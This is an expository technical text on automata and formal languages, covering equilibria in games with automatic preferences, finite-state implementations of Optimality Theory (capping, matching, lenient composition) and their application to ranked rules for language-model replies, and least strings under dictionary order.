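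The main question about these games is whether they have a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Some have none, even with a single player. Suppose the player can wait at one vertex for any number of steps before moving to a target. The player prefers to reach the target as late as possible, but would rather reach it than wait forever. Waiting one more step before moving is always better, so the player has no best strategy. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that an equilibrium always exists if every player's preference is recognizable, transitive and reflexive (each play is at least as good as itself). Such a preference has only finitely many grades, so no player can keep improving forever.

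For synchronous preferences in general, the 2025 paper gave an algorithm for deciding whether an equilibrium exists, with a running time doubly exponential in the number of players. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) showed that polynomial memory is enough. The table combines both papers' results.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
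| Is a preference transitive? Is it reflexive? | NL-complete, so solvable in polynomial time |
| Do given finite-memory strategies form an equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does the game have an equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does it have one that every player prefers to a given play? | PSPACE-complete |
| In a two-player game with opposed preferences, can one player guarantee a result better than a given play? | Equivalent to finding the winner of a parity game, which is in both NP and coNP |
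| Can a leader announce a strategy to which some equilibrium response gives the leader a good enough result? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a leader announce a strategy to which every equilibrium response does so? | Undecidable |

The check for transitivity is useful because the definition of a synchronous relation allows cycles. Someone who compares options on cost, performance and reliability may prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The algorithms of Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues also work for such preferences.

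The undecidable case needs only a leader and one other player. The proof uses an infinite version of Post's correspondence problem, where the goal is to find an infinite sequence of string pairs from a given list so that the left-hand strings join up into the same infinite string as the right-hand strings. The leader's strategy encodes a proposed solution along infinitely many branches of the game. The other player's automaton compares branches symbol by symbol and prefers one to another only where the pieces match. If the solution is correct, every branch has a better one, so there is no equilibrium response and the leader's condition holds trivially. If the solution contains an error, the other player has no reason to leave some branch, which gives an equilibrium that violates the leader's condition.

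If the leader's strategy is given as a finite-memory machine, the same condition becomes decidable, and checking it is PSPACE-complete. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues leave open which of their results hold for rational preferences, but they expect many of the problems to become undecidable.

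## Choosing the least-violating output

Phonologists used to describe pronunciation with rewriting rules, such as the one that turns *N* into *n* in *intractable*, and a single transducer can apply a sequence of such rules. When Optimality Theory replaced the rules with ranked constraints in the 1990s, it became unclear whether a transducer could still map a word's stored form to its pronunciation. Frank and Satta, in *Optimality Theory and the Generative Complexity of Constraint Violability* (1998), worked out conditions under which it can.

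The model has a generator and an ordered list of constraints. The generator, which linguists call GEN, is a relation that pairs each input with its candidates, possibly infinitely many. Each constraint gives every candidate a violation count. The first constraint removes all candidates except those with the lowest count, the second does the same to the candidates that are left, and so on down the list. The candidates left at the end are the outputs. No constraint can remove every candidate, because it removes one only if another has a lower count.

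Suppose the first constraint counts unrequested personal details and the second counts clumsy sentences. Three candidate replies have counts (2, 0), (1, 4) and (1, 3). The first constraint removes (2, 0), and the second removes (1, 4). The reply with (1, 3) wins, although it breaks both constraints and has more violations in total than (2, 0).

Frank and Satta assume that GEN is a rational relation and that, for every number *k*, the strings with exactly *k* violations of a given constraint form a regular language. If GEN exceeded the power of a transducer, the whole system trivially would too. They observe that nearly all the constraints linguists had proposed meet the second condition, because each counts the occurrences of a few short patterns.

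A constraint in this model depends only on the candidate, but some constraints, such as "delete nothing", concern the difference between input and output. The candidate therefore has to contain the input. Symbols that the speaker drops stay in the candidate, marked as silent, and a constraint against deletion counts these marks.

### One input at a time

For any single input, the best outputs form a regular set. The candidates form a regular set because GEN is rational. If the lowest violation count among them is *k*, the strings with exactly *k* violations also form a regular set. The candidates that survive the constraint are the intersection of these two sets, so they form a regular set too, and the same argument applies to the next constraint.

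This proof does not show how to find *k* when there are too many candidates to list. Ellison solved that problem in 1994 for constraints whose penalties add up. His method first combines the automaton for the candidates with the machines for all the constraints. Each path through the combined machine spells out a candidate, and each transition carries a list of penalties, one for each constraint in order of priority. We add the lists along a path position by position to get its score, and we compare two scores at the first position where they differ.

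The method then labels each state with the best score of any path that leads to it. It begins at the starting state and always continues from the best-scoring state it has not yet processed, as a route planner does to find the shortest route. This works because extending a path can never improve its score. Finally, the method deletes every transition that reaches a state with a worse score than that state's label. Ellison proves that only optimal paths remain, so the result is an automaton for the best candidates.

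His example is the Arabic word *alqalamu*. One regular expression describes 64 ways of dividing it into syllables, some with slots that contain no sound. The higher constraint requires every syllable to begin with a consonant slot, and the lower one requires every slot to contain a sound. Only *al-qa-la-mu*, with an empty consonant slot before the first vowel, achieves the best score, which is no violations of the higher constraint and one of the lower.

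Ellison's method needs at most about *t* × log *s* comparisons of scores, where *t* is the number of transitions in the combined machine and *s* is the number of states. Because it works on states instead of candidates, it can handle an infinite candidate set. But each new input requires a new automaton and a new search. A transducer for the whole relation between inputs and outputs would need no search and could also run backwards, from an output to the inputs that lead to it.

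### Yes-or-no constraints

Frank and Satta prove that this transducer exists if every constraint is yes-or-no, meaning it separates a regular set of acceptable strings from all others without distinguishing degrees of violation. The proof handles one constraint at a time. Let *R* be the relation between each input and its remaining candidates, and let *L* be the set of strings that satisfy the next constraint. If an input has any candidates in *L*, we want to keep only those. Otherwise, we want to keep all its candidates.

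1. Keep only the pairs in *R* whose second string is in *L*. This gives a relation *R*₁, which is rational because a transducer can run an automaton for *L* on its second tape.
2. Erase the second tape of *R*₁. This leaves the set *X* of inputs that have at least one satisfying candidate, and *X* is regular.
3. Take the complement of *X*, which is also regular. It contains the inputs that no remaining candidate can satisfy.
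4. Keep only the pairs in *R* whose first string is in this complement. This gives a second rational relation, *R*₂.
5. Combine *R*₁ and *R*₂. The union is rational because a nondeterministic transducer can choose at the start which of the two to follow.

Starting from GEN, we repeat these steps for each constraint in order of priority. The proof works because step 3 takes the complement of a set of strings, not of a rational relation, whose complement may not be rational. The same proof covers constraints with any fixed number of grades, such as a count that stops at three, because we can replace each one with several yes-or-no constraints.

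For example, suppose an editing program may cut at most one passage from a draft, and the constraint forbids two violations in a row. The candidates for *baab* are *baab* itself, *aab*, *bab* and *baa*. Only *bab* satisfies the constraint, so only *bab* survives. The candidates for *aaa* are *aaa* and *aa*. Neither satisfies the constraint, so both survive. A finite automaton can recognize *X*, the set of drafts that are already acceptable or that one cut can repair.

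The transducer may be very large because erasing a tape generally leaves a nondeterministic automaton. Making that automaton deterministic in order to take its complement can increase the number of states exponentially, and this may happen again at every constraint.

### Two candidates and one counter

The theorem fails for constraints that count without limit. Markus Hiller first proved this, and Frank and Satta give Paul Smolensky's version of Hiller's example. The inputs are the strings *aⁿbᵐ*. Each input has two candidates, the input itself and the string *bⁿaᵐ*, which has every *a* changed to *b* and every *b* to *a*. The only constraint gives one violation for each *a*.

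| Input | Violations if copied | Violations if exchanged | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abbb* | 1 | 3 | *abbb* |
| *aaabb* | 3 | 2 | *bbbaa* |
| *aabb* | 2 | 2 | *aabb* and *bbaa* |

Both parts of the system are simple. GEN chooses at the start whether to copy the letters or exchange them and then works letter by letter, and the constraint needs only a one-state weighted automaton. But no transducer accepts exactly the pairs of inputs and their least-violating outputs.

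Suppose a two-tape finite automaton did pair each input with its least-violating output or outputs. We could restrict its second tape to strings that begin with *a* and end in *b*. No exchanged candidate has this form, so the remaining pairs are those in which the input has both letters and copying is at least as good as exchanging. Erasing the second tape would then give a finite automaton for the strings *aⁿbᵐ* with 1 ≤ *n* ≤ *m*. No such automaton exists, for the same reason that none can enforce the rule that at most half of an answer's passages may be violations.

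With a yes-or-no constraint, a finite automaton can recognize the inputs that have an acceptable candidate. Here, an automaton would need unlimited memory to recognize the inputs for which copying is the least-violating output.

### Following the majority

Familiar constraints can have the same effect as the exchange of letters, which may look contrived. Hao (2019), in *Finite-state Optimality Theory*, discusses an example from Gerdemann and Hulden in which GEN may insert, change or delete any symbols. Inputs consist of *a*'s and *b*'s, and outputs may also contain *c*. The four constraints, from highest to lowest priority, penalize inserting a symbol, changing one, putting *a* and *b* next to each other, and deleting a symbol. The table gives the violations for six candidates for the input *aaabb*.

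| Candidate | Insertions | Changes | *ab* or *ba* | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aaabb* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *aaacbb* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *aaaaa* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *bbbbb* | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *aaa* (best) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *bb* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first three constraints leave only candidates that make no changes except deletions and have no *a* next to a *b*. The last constraint ranks *aaa*, which deletes two symbols, above *bb*, which deletes three. For any input *aⁿbᵐ*, the output keeps whichever letter is more frequent. No transducer can do this for all inputs. If one could, restricting its outputs to strings of *a*'s would give an automaton for the inputs with at least as many *a*'s as *b*'s.

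Only the last constraint has to count violations. Deleting everything always satisfies the other three, so they could be yes-or-no constraints, and the first theorem would cover them.

The rule about consistent British or American spelling leads to the same problem. A two-state min-plus automaton can compute the minimum number of words that must change, but no transducer can write out a correction that changes only that many, because it would have to determine which spelling is in the majority.

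Eisner treats such results as evidence against Optimality Theory, since linguists have not found a language in which sounds adapt to whichever kind is more common in the word. If no language counts in this way, a theory of language has a good reason to leave counting out. That reason does not apply to model outputs, because an editor making a text consistent may sensibly follow the majority. The transducer's limitation is then a real drawback.

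### When the order itself is rational

Eisner's 2002 paper gives a more general condition under which a single transducer can replace the whole system. There, each constraint is a transducer that inserts a mark into the candidate at every violation, and a separate order ranks the marked candidates. If GEN, the constraints and the order are all rational, and the order only compares candidates for the same input, then the relation between inputs and best outputs is also rational.

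As in Frank and Satta's proof, we deal with one constraint at a time:

1. Pair each input with its remaining candidates, and insert the marks for the next constraint.
2. Feed the result into the transducer for the order. This pairs each input with every marked string that is worse than one of the input's own candidates.
3. Erase the first tape. This leaves the set of all losing strings, for all inputs together, and the set is regular.
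4. Take the complement of this set, and keep only those pairs from step 1 whose marked candidate is in the complement.
5. Delete the marks.

After the last constraint, one more transducer extracts the output from each surviving candidate.

The order must compare only candidates for the same input, because step 3 puts the losers for all inputs into one set. Suppose every possible reply to one prompt has at least one violation, while some reply to another prompt has none. If the order compared replies to different prompts, every reply to the first prompt would be in the set of losers, and that prompt would have no output.

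In the special case of yes-or-no constraints, the order ranks a candidate with no violation marks above any candidate for the same input that has some. A transducer can check this while it matches the two copies of the input.

The theorem and Smolensky's example together prove that the order "fewer violations" is not rational when it compares only candidates for the same input. GEN and the constraint in the example are rational, so if the order were rational too, the theorem would imply that a transducer exists for the whole system, but no such transducer exists.

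For the input *aⁿbᵐ*, the copied candidate has its marks in the first *n* positions and the exchanged candidate has its marks in the last *m*. A transducer therefore cannot match the inputs and cancel the marks at the same time.

A finite automaton may still be able to handle a particular system that includes a counting constraint. English speakers prefer syllables that end in a vowel, so they would divide a made-up word *bibambam…bam* as *bi-bam-bam-…-bam* and not as *bib-am-bam-…-bam*. If *bam* occurs *k* times, the first division has *k* syllables that end in a consonant and the second has *k* + 1. An automaton that read only the violation marks would need at least *k* + 2 states to tell them apart, but it can read the sounds instead. Eisner points out that when a syllable ending in a consonant comes before one that begins with a vowel, as in *bib-am*, this may be enough to show that the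 division is not the best, since the consonant could move to the next syllable. This shortcut is valid only if the higher-ranked constraints allow the move.

According to Hao, an algorithm that Riggle published in 2004 is meant to build an equivalent transducer from a system of constraints, but it may never finish. Under the theorems, a designer therefore has a guarantee for some kinds of constraint and has to search case by case for the rest.

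### From an output back to its inputs

Listeners do the reverse of the speaker's task, recovering the stored form from a pronunciation. Eisner shows that this can be harder for finite-state machines. In his example, the inputs are strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, and the output may have brackets around it. One constraint allows brackets only at the edges of the string. A lower-ranked constraint penalizes each *a* inside brackets and each *b* outside them. The best output has no brackets if the input has more *a*'s than *b*'s, and brackets around the whole string if it has fewer. If the numbers are equal, both outputs are best.

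For each input, the best outputs necessarily form a regular set. But an output without brackets could have come from any input with at least as many *a*'s as *b*'s, and these inputs do not form a regular set.

A similar case arises with a chatbot that can either answer all the requests in a prompt or decline them all. Answering incurs one violation for each forbidden request (*a*), and declining incurs one for each permitted request (*b*). Choosing between the two replies for a given prompt is easy. Answering is at least as good as declining when at most half the requests are forbidden, but no finite automaton recognizes exactly the prompts that meet this condition, even though no rule mentions a proportion. An auditor therefore could not use one to identify exactly which prompts get an answer.

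### How far counting reaches, and what it costs

Frank and Satta left open how far beyond transducers these systems go. Lamont (2021), in *Optimizing over subsequences generates context-sensitive languages*, showed that they can produce languages that are not even context-free. A context-free language, such as *aⁿbⁿ*, is one that a finite automaton with a stack can recognize. Lamont's constraints penalize patterns whose symbols may be far apart. Such penalties can grow too fast for a weighted automaton to compute, as those of Generalized Alignment do. For example, the pattern "an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it" occurs *n*² times in *aⁿbⁿ*.

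A follow-up, *Optimality Theory implements complex functions with simple constraints*, uses only constraints on patterns of adjacent symbols and still obtains a function that requires keeping several unlimited counts at once. The talk *Optimality Theory is not computable*, also by Lamont, makes the stronger claim in its title. That claim cannot apply to the systems Ellison considered, because his method finds the best candidates for every input.

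Ellison's method always finishes, but it may take too long. Its running time depends on the size of the combined machine, and the state counts multiply, so ten constraints with ten states each could give ten billion states. This factor is constant if the list of constraints is fixed, but a general-purpose program has to accept whatever constraints its users write. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory* (Eisner, 2000) proved that finding the best output is OptP-complete when the constraints are part of the input. This puts it among the hardest problems of finding the best of exponentially many possibilities, like finding the length of the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

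That class covers only problems whose possibilities are short enough to write down in polynomial time. Hao proved in 2024 that finding the best output is PSPACE-complete for finite-state constraints in general. It is at least this hard because we can use it to decide whether several finite automata all accept some common string, which is a well-known PSPACE-complete problem. We make every string a candidate and add one yes-or-no constraint for each automaton, which a string violates if the automaton rejects it. The best candidate then has no violations exactly when the automata accept a common string.

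The shortest such string may be very long. Suppose the candidates are all non-empty strings of *a*'s, and six constraints require the length to be divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 respectively. The six automata have 41 states in total, but the shortest candidate that satisfies all six constraints has 30,030 symbols.

None of these constraints counts violations, so the hardness comes from how they combine. It also affects systems that Frank and Satta's theorem covers. The theorem guarantees that a transducer exists, but building it may be impractical.

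### Prompts and replies

In the natural mapping to language models, the prompt is the input, the possible replies are the candidates and the rules for replies are the constraints. The constraints carry over well, at least where an automaton can detect violations, but the generator does not.

A language model normally gives every token some probability at every step, so every string is a possible reply to every prompt unless the decoder excludes unlikely tokens. The relation that pairs every prompt with every string is rational, but it is useless for choosing a reply, because a fixed sentence about the weather breaks no privacy rule and would be among the best replies to any question. In Optimality Theory, constraints against inserting, changing and deleting symbols keep the output close to the input. These constraints cannot substitute for a requirement that the reply be relevant, because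 a relevant reply may have little text in common with its prompt.

The theorems that guarantee a transducer for the best output do not apply to a model's replies in general, because they require a transducer that relates prompts to sensible replies, and none exists even for some very simple requests. If someone asks a model to write a string *w* twice, the correct reply is *ww*. If a transducer could handle all such requests, erasing its first tape would give a finite automaton for the strings of the form *ww*. No such automaton exists, because these strings do not form a regular language.

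They do apply to some of the programs around a model. A program that redacts or corrects a finished draft can be a transducer, with the draft as its input and the permitted edits as its candidates. If its rules are all yes-or-no, Frank and Satta's construction combines the program and its rules into one machine. If it must make as few changes as possible, as in the spelling example, there may be no such machine. Ellison's method is useful when the permitted replies to a prompt form a regular set, for instance because they must follow a template. It finds the replies with the fewest violations, but doesn't account for how likely each one is under the model.

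Most systems can avoid the problem by drawing, say, twenty replies from the model, counting the violations in each and returning the reply with the fewest. An ordinary program can store and compare twenty numbers, so it does not matter that no transducer could do the same for all inputs. The result is only the best of the twenty, and the model may be able to produce a better reply.

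## Two finite-state substitutes for counting: capping and matching

Some systems of counting constraints have no equivalent transducer. To build transducers where possible, computational linguists found two substitutes for an unlimited count. Capping treats all counts above a limit as equal. Matching ignores the count and compares the places where two candidates have violations.

### Capping the count

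A constraint with a cap of *k* treats all counts of *k* or more violations the same. We can split it into *k* yes-or-no constraints, which for a cap of 2 are "no violations" and "at most one violation". A transducer for the capped system then exists whenever GEN is rational, by Frank and Satta's theorem on yes-or-no constraints.

Suppose the editing program, which may cut at most one passage from a draft, should now leave as few violations as possible. For the draft *aab*, cutting an *a* leaves one violation and every other candidate has two, so a cap of 2 gives the right result. For *aaab*, cutting an *a* leaves two violations and every other candidate has three. No candidate satisfies either yes-or-no constraint, so they all survive, and the program may return the draft unchanged. Under a cap of 2, two violations count the same as three or 40. A cap of any size *k* fails in the same way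 on every draft with more than *k* violations.

Karttunen shows what happens if yes-or-no constraints eliminate every candidate that violates them, even when this leaves none. He uses five constraints from Prince and Smolensky's original account of Optimality Theory. These constraints divide a word into syllables by assigning its sounds to slots. A sound without a slot is not pronounced.

| Constraint | Requirement |
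|---|---|
| HaveOns | Every syllable starts with a consonant slot. |
| NoCoda | No syllable ends with a consonant slot. |
| FillNuc | No vowel slot is empty. |
| Parse | Every sound of the input has a slot. |
| FillOns | No consonant slot at the start of a syllable is empty. |

If we treat all five as hard constraints, we get a six-state transducer that divides *panama* correctly but has no output for *america*, since every candidate for *america* violates at least one of them. Karttunen therefore defines lenient composition, which enforces a constraint only for inputs that have a candidate satisfying it. It gives the same result as Frank and Satta's construction, but it is a single operation that a programmer can apply to one constraint after another.

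With the constraints ranked in the order of the table, this system gives three outputs for *bebop*.

| Output | Sounds without a slot | Violations of Parse |
|---|---|---|
| *be* | second *b*, *o*, *p* | 3 |
| *be-bo* | *p* | 1 |
| *bo* | first *b*, *e*, *p* | 3 |

The *p* cannot have a slot because it would have to either end a syllable, violating NoCoda, or start one with an empty vowel slot, violating FillNuc, and both constraints rank above Parse. All three remaining candidates therefore violate Parse, and a yes-or-no version of Parse keeps them all. Karttunen follows Parse with weaker versions that allow one missing sound, two missing sounds and so on, which leaves only *be-bo*.

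The transducer for the whole system has 66 states with the plain version of Parse and 248 with a version that distinguishes up to five violations. According to Eisner, a capped constraint typically has about *k* times as many states as the original, because the machine's state has to include the count.

Karttunen acknowledged that his method cannot express a general preference for fewer violations, but he expected the counts to be small in practice. That is reasonable for single words, but Eisner warned that *k* may have to be quite large for whole phrases, and a language model's answer can be much longer than a phrase.

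An output that stays below the cap on every constraint is correct. If it reaches the cap on any constraint, it may be wrong, and we can raise the cap, rebuild the transducer and try again. Eisner also describes a version with an additional hard constraint, which makes the transducer return nothing when even the best output has too many violations.

### Comparing the places

We can find the best output for *bebop* without counting. All three candidates leave out the *p*, but *be* and *bo* leave out other sounds too. Gerdemann and van Noord (2000), in *Approximation and Exactness in Finite State Optimality Theory*, turn this observation into a method that discards a candidate if another candidate for the same input has violations at only some of the same places and nowhere else.

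For each constraint, the method works as follows:

1. Mark every violation and erase the syllable structure, which leaves the sounds of the input and the marks. With @ as the mark, the three candidates become *be@b@o@p*, *bebo@p* and *@b@ebo@p*.
2. Add one or more marks to these strings in every possible way. Among many other strings, *bebo@p* gives *be@b@o@p* and *@b@ebo@p*.
3. Put syllable structure back in every possible way, and discard all candidates that appear in the resulting set.
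4. Erase the marks from the remaining candidates.

This never discards a candidate with the fewest violations, because every string in the set has more marks than some candidate for the same input. A transducer can make the comparison because the marks it checks are in the same places as the input symbols it matches.

For the ranking in the *bebop* example, matching produces a 22-state transducer that gives the right outputs for inputs of any length. A capped transducer needs 470 states to give the right outputs for inputs of up to ten letters.

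Eisner's explanation is that most phonology is local. Satisfying a constraint in one place does not usually prevent a speaker from satisfying it in another, so the best candidate's competitors have violations everywhere it does, and in other places too. The editing program is similar. If a draft has *n* violations, a candidate that cuts one still has the other *n* − 1, and a candidate that cuts none has all *n*. Matching therefore discards exactly the right candidates, however long the draft is.

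### When the violations do not line up

Matching keeps a worse candidate unless another candidate's violations occur at only some of the same places. Gerdemann and van Noord give *arts* as an example. Suppose Parse now has the highest priority and NoCoda the lowest. Two ways to divide the word are *ar-tVs* and *a-rVt-sV*, where *V* marks an empty vowel slot. The first violates FillNuc once, after the *t*, and the second violates it twice, after the *r* and after the *s*. Matching keeps both because the violations are in different places.

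The remedy is to let marks move before we add new ones. If we move the mark in *ar-tVs* from after the *t* to after the *r*, and then add a mark after the *s*, we get the marks of *a-rVt-sV*, so the method can discard *a-rVt-sV*. One round of moves can shift any number of marks, as long as each move ends before the next begins, so the transducer has to track at most one displaced mark at a time. With *n* rounds, it can track up to *n*.

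Prince and Smolensky distinguish nine rankings of the five constraints. Gerdemann and van Noord found that matching is exact for all nine, with at most one round of moves per constraint. The table gives the number of states for four of the rankings.

| Ranking, from highest to lowest | Matching, exact for all inputs | Capping, exact up to 5 letters | Up to 10 letters | Up to 15 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
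| HaveOns, NoCoda, FillNuc, Parse, FillOns | 22 | 220 | 470 | 720 |
| HaveOns, NoCoda, Parse, FillNuc, FillOns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| HaveOns, FillOns, Parse, FillNuc, NoCoda | 28 | 1,169 | 8,269 | 22,634 |
| Parse, FillOns, HaveOns, FillNuc, NoCoda | 20 | 4,567 | 16,777 | 50,502 |

In the third ranking, a capped transducer for ten letters has to distinguish up to eight violations of Parse, five of FillNuc and four of NoCoda, and the state counts multiply. Capped transducers also take much longer to build. For the last ranking, matching took 1.1 seconds of computing time, and capping for fifteen letters took 757. In the second ranking, capping adds no overhead.

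An algorithm can check whether one of Gerdemann and van Noord's transducers is exact, so they did not have to test them on sample words. It marks the violations of a constraint in the surviving outputs and erases everything except the marks. If some input now has two different strings of marks, a worse candidate has survived. It is decidable whether a transducer ever gives two outputs for the same input. A designer can therefore start with no moves and add rounds until every constraint passes the test.

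If capping works by distinguishing up to *N* violations, then matching works with at most *N* rounds of moves. But for some systems, no number of rounds is enough. In *Practical Finite State Optimality Theory*, Gerdemann and Hulden (2012) test matching on four constraints that together make the output keep whichever letter is in the majority. With one round of moves, the transducer gives the correct output for *aab* and *abb* but gives two outputs for *aaabb*. A second round fixes *aaabb* but not *aaaabbb*.

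Bíró's *Squeezing the Infinite into the Finite* explains why such cases never end. If one candidate has all its violations near the beginning and another has all of them near the end, the number of displaced marks the transducer may have to remember has no limit. Gerdemann and Hulden leave open whether an algorithm can tell in advance if a system will ever pass the test.

### Extending the method

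In the syllable examples, GEN adds structure but leaves the input sounds unchanged, so corresponding places are easy to identify. Gerdemann and Hulden extend matching to generators that also insert, delete and change sounds. Each candidate records what happened to each sound: *[a]* stands for an unchanged *a*, *(a)[e]* for an *a* that became *e*, *(a)[]* for a deleted *a*, and *()[d]* for an inserted *d*. These records differ between candidates, so the marks no longer line up automatically. The transducer therefore runs GEN backwards to recover the input, then forwards to produce all the other candidates, before it adds marks.

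Gerdemann and Hulden tested a version of the method on a published analysis of Finnish stress with nine constraints. Only one constraint required a round of moves, and the result was an exact transducer with 134 states that accepts words of any length. Karttunen's earlier implementation of the same analysis used caps and worked only for a small, fixed set of words. He had also written conventional rules for Finnish stress and found two words for which the rules and the constraints disagreed. An algorithm can use an exact transducer to search all possible words for such disagreements.

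Jäger (2002), in *Gradient constraints in finite state OT*, generalizes matching beyond the comparison of places. Each constraint becomes a transducer that turns a candidate directly into worse candidates, without using marks. Bíró, in *Quadratic Alignment Constraints and Finite State Optimality Theory*, summarizes the conditions under which this gives a transducer for the whole system, assuming that GEN is rational:

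- Each constraint depends only on the form of the candidate and not on the input it came from.
- Each constraint is rational. This means that there is a rational relation which, for any two candidates for the same input, contains the pair exactly when the first is better.
- Optimality is global. A string that loses for one input must not be the best output for another.

The relation in the second condition may also contain pairs of strings that do not compete, but these pairs must not eliminate the best output for any other input. "Fewer violations" fails this requirement, just as it fails the condition in Eisner's theorem. Jäger also proves that the strategy does not work for bidirectional Optimality Theory, where a form and its meaning must each be the best for the other.

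Gerdemann and van Noord's method cannot handle Generalized Alignment. The method needs a transducer that inserts one mark per penalty point, and Bíró proves that no transducer can do this for Generalized Alignment. The penalties grow too fast for a transducer, just as they do for a weighted automaton. Even his approximation for words with at most three feet has 472 states.

### Rules for model outputs

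Capping uses only the number of violations in each output, so it can compare any two replies to a prompt. If a system would reject every reply with three or more personal details anyway, a cap of 3 doesn't change its choice. But if every available reply has at least three and the system has to return one, it may return a reply with thirty personal details instead of one with three, because the cap treats both counts as three.

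With several ranked rules, a cap can also reverse the result. Suppose the first rule counts personal details and the second counts clumsy sentences, and two replies have counts (2, 1) and (6, 0). The first reply should win because it has fewer personal details. With a cap of 2 on personal details, the replies tie on the first rule, and the reply with six personal details wins on the second because it has no clumsy sentences. Eisner's version that returns nothing above the cap would avoid this, since the system could then refuse to answer or generate new replies.

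Matching can go wrong in the same way when it leaves the choice between two candidates to a lower rule. It also requires a common set of places, which two independently written replies do not have. The third passage of one need not correspond to anything in the other. Matching is therefore better suited to comparing different edits of one draft, or different ways of filling in the same template.

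If an editing program can repair each passage without affecting the others, matching is exact. The best version then has violations only in passages that the program cannot repair, and every worse version has those violations and others. Matching can be inexact if the edits compete. Suppose a draft is too long, and the program has to remove one half. If the first half has three violations and the second has six, the program should keep the first. But the violations are in different places, so plain matching keeps both versions. Discarding the worse one would take three rounds of moves, and more if both halves had more violations.

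Both substitutes are for machines that must work for every input. For a single input, Bíró shows that a variant of matching is always exact. It erases everything except the violation marks, adds at least one mark, and then inserts arbitrary text. This produces every string with more violations than the best candidate, wherever the violations are, so we can discard these strings without knowing the lowest count in advance. A system that can build a new automaton for each draft therefore doesn't need a cap or violations that line up.

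## Dictionary order on strings

A violation count cannot fall below zero, so every non-empty set of candidates includes one with the fewest violations. Some orders on strings rank every two different strings but still leave some non-empty sets without a best string. Dictionary order is the standard example. In this section, *a* and *b* are plain letters that don't mark violations, *a* comes before *b*, and the best string is the one that comes first.

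### Two orders

Berthé, Frougny and colleagues (2019), in *The carry propagation of the successor function*, define the two usual ways of ordering strings:

- In dictionary order, *u* comes before *v* if *u* is a proper prefix of *v*, or if *u* has the earlier letter at the first position where they differ.
- In length-first order, *u* comes before *v* if *u* is shorter, or if they have the same length and *u* comes before *v* in dictionary order.

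Given two different strings, either one is a prefix of the other or there is a first position where they differ, so both orders always put one of them first. Both orders are also synchronous relations.

Length-first order puts the numeral 9 before 10, as in arithmetic, but dictionary order puts 10 before 9, which is why some computers list *file10* before *file9*. The table shows how both orders sort strings of *a*'s and *b*'s.

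| | Dictionary order | Length-first order |
|---|---|---|
| The list begins | ε, *a*, *aa*, *aaa*, … | ε, *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb*, *aaa*, … |
| Strings before *b* | Infinitely many | ε and *a* |
| Strings between *a* and *b* | Infinitely many | None |

### A chain that descends for ever

The strings *b*, *ab*, *aab*, *aaab* and so on form the regular language *a*\**b*, which a two-state automaton accepts. This language has no least string in dictionary order, because adding an *a* to the front of any of its strings gives an earlier one. For instance, *aab* comes before *ab* because they first differ at the second letter, where *aab* has an *a* and *ab* has a *b*.

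There may therefore be no best output, even though any two outputs can be compared. For the same reason, the player who wanted to reach a target as late as possible, but still reach it, had no best strategy.

Methods that choose an output by removing every candidate worse than some other candidate would leave no candidates here. Ellison also compares candidates by the first difference between their lists of penalties, but his method always leaves a winner because the lists all have the same length and no entry can decrease forever.

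A limit on length restores a best output, but which output is best then depends on the limit. Among the strings of *a*\**b* with at most 100 letters, the first in dictionary order is 99 *a*'s followed by a *b*. Raising the limit to 200 changes the first string to 199 *a*'s followed by a *b*.

Length-first order has no infinite descending sequences. Only finitely many strings are no longer than a given string, so only finitely many can come before it. Every non-empty set therefore has a least element, which makes length-first order a well-order. For example, the least string of *a*\**b* is *b*. But length-first order is a well-order because it ranks every shorter string ahead of every longer one, and people rarely want that from a preference over replies.

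### Finding the least string

For a regular language, a short procedure finds the least string in dictionary order or shows that there is none. We need a deterministic automaton for a non-empty language, and we first delete its dead ends, which are the states from which no final state can be reached. Then we begin in the starting state and repeat these steps:

1. If the current state is final, stop. The letters read so far form the least string.
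2. Otherwise, follow the transition with the earliest available letter.
3. If it leads to a state we have already visited, stop. The language has no least string.

To see why this works, let *p* be the letters read so far. At every stage, the strings in the language that begin with *p* come before all its other strings. This is true at the start, when *p* is empty. If the current state is not final, *p* itself is not in the language, so every string in the language that begins with *p* has a next letter. At least one such string exists because we deleted the dead ends. Those with the earliest possible next letter come first, so the claim stays true after we add that letter to *p*.

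If the current state is final, the string *p* read so far is in the language and comes before all its extensions, so it is the least string. If a state repeats, the walk would follow the same loop forever without reaching a final state. The language then has no least string, because such a string would have to begin with every prefix read on the walk, and these prefixes eventually grow longer than any finite string.

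An automaton with *r* states must stop or repeat a state within *r* steps, so the least string, if there is one, has fewer than *r* letters.

The two-state automaton for *a*\**b* starts in a non-final state. The earliest letter, *a*, leads back to the same state, so the procedure stops after one step and reports that there is no least string. A decoder that always wrote the earliest permitted letter would produce *a*'s until it reached its length limit.

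The language of strings with at least three letters and no two *a*'s in a row has a least string. The automaton's state records the last letter and the number of letters read, up to three. To find the least string, we first read *a*. A second *a* would lead to a dead end, so we read *b*, and then we can read *a* again. We have now read three letters and are in a final state, so the least string is *aba*.

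When the procedure finds no least string, the limit of its endless walk is an infinite string. For *a*\**b*, the limit is *aaa*…, which comes before every string in the language but is not a possible output. *Faster Prefix-Sorting Algorithms for Deterministic Finite Automata* (Kim, Olivares and Prezza, 2023) proves a mirror image of this result, in which strings are compared from the last letter backwards. The greatest lower bound of the strings that lead to a given state is one of those strings exactly when it is finite.

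### A least string is not a guarantee for every subset

The language with least string *aba* also contains *babb*, *bababb*, *babababb* and so on, which descend for ever. If a designer later adds a hard constraint that only these strings satisfy, no output is best, even though infinitely many are permitted. To guarantee a best output under every constraint that permits at least one string, the language must be well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty subset of it has a least string.

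Bloom and Zhang (2010), in *A Note on Ordinal DFAs*, give a test for languages over two letters. It looks for a state with two properties:

- A path that begins with *a* leads from the state back to itself.
- A path that begins with *b* leads from the state to a final state.

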